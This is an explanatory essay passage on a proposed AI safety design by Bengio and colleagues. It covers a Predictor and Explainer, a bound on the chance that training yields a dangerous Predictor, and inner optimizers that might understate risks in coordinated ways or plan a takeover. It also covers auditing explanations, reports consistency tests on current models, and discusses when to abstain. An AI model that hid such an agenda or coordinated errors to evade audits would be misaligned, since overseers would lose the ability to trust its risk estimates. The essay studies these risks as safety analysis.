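Bengio and colleagues consider this objection and do not claim that their training rules out inner optimizers. They reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. To cause a harm that is unlikely to happen by accident, the Predictor would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many queries, or by a very large amount. They argue that very few of the possible Predictors with a given training loss make errors coordinated in this way.

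Their main theorem expresses the argument as a product:

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. But in practice, nobody can compute either number directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors at some level of loss would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

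To illustrate how small R might be, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail missed 100 dangerous messages to each. If 1% of Predictors would make any single one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because an inner optimizer with one internal goal could produce all 10,000 mistakes, which would make them dependent.

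Rewarding search could also make C large. Suppose that before training, only one in a million Predictors at a certain level of loss contains a useful search procedure, and that all the dangerous Predictors are among those that do. If the hard queries lead training to favour search until nearly every Predictor has it, the share of dangerous ones could rise a millionfold, even though training never favoured danger itself. The bound would then be reassuring only if R were much smaller than one in a million. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental links between danger and general capability. The disagreement is about how strong the links are, and their paper proposes testing whether features visible during training predict which Predictors are dangerous.

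In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues give another reason to expect no hidden agenda. They argue that an inference network never has enough computation, so using any of it to plan a takeover would make its predictions worse somewhere else. This argument is strongest for hard queries. An easy query uses the same fixed number of layers, so some of that computation may be left over. A mix of mostly easy queries could therefore weaken both the reward for search and the penalty for computation that serves some other purpose. The network would still need to store the hidden procedure in its weights, which takes up capacity on every query.

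### Sending hard queries to the Explainer, or not answering

The system could answer easy queries in one pass, use the Explainer for hard ones and decline to answer when both methods leave too much uncertainty. Li and colleagues used a similar procedure, running slower samplers only when a check on the network's answer failed.

Training may still reward internal search even if the system uses the Explainer at run time. If training also pushes the direct answer towards the posterior on hard queries, it rewards the network for working more of them out internally. Designers could reduce this reward by leaving the hardest queries out of the direct network's training, but the system's answers would then be less reliable whenever it failed to recognize one of those queries as hard.

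The Explainer has a safety advantage because its proposed statements can be inspected. Bengio and colleagues argue that an inner optimizer would have to reveal itself in these explanations or else keep making coordinated errors. A direct answer is a single number with no explanation, so the more queries the system answers in one pass, the fewer explanations there are to audit.

To choose between the two methods, the system needs some sign that a direct answer is unreliable. It could compare the direct answer with the average over proposed statements, since the two should be equal if all the probabilities are consistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, made this comparison for seven current language models. A typical question describes several news sources' past accuracy and asks how likely a new claim is to be true. The models gave a direct probability and, in separate conversations,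 the probabilities needed to calculate the same answer by averaging over a hidden factor, such as whether a source is careful.

The two results were close for the best models, differing by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For weaker models, some of the differences persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, answers with larger differences tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the log odds differed by more than 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they differed by at most 0.1. Differences above 0.5 occurred in 2 of 130 cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and in 32 of 130 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

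The models reasoned before giving each of these "direct" answers, using between about 400 and 17,000 tokens on average, so these were not one-pass answers. The test therefore shows that disagreement between the two methods can reveal errors, but it doesn't show how often it would reveal them for the Predictor.

It also doesn't show that the slower method is always better. In cases with large differences, averaging was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had smaller errors on average. DeepSeek's mistakes came mainly from wrong probabilities for the hidden factor. If the Predictor assigns wrong probabilities to the statements the Explainer proposes, averaging will carry those errors into the answer.

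Even when the two results nearly matched, the direct answers were off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log odds, depending on the model, which is roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. The comparison also takes extra queries. Potash's method needs five for a hidden factor with two possible values and seven for one with three, so running it on every question would use up much of the computation that one-pass answers save.

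To decide when to refuse, the system needs an estimate of how large the Predictor's error could be. If an action is acceptable only when its probability of harm is below 1%, and the Predictor may be off by 0.4 percentage points, the system should accept the action only when the estimate is below 0.6%. If the possible error is more than 1 percentage point, it can't accept any action. For a limit of one in a million, the error on the query in question has to be smaller than one in a million, and an average test error is far from enough to establish that.

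Bengio and colleagues recommend abstaining in safety-critical settings when uncertainty is large. They assume in their analysis that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but note that situations where not answering is risky need a different threshold. A doctor who gets no estimate for a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms still has to decide on a treatment.
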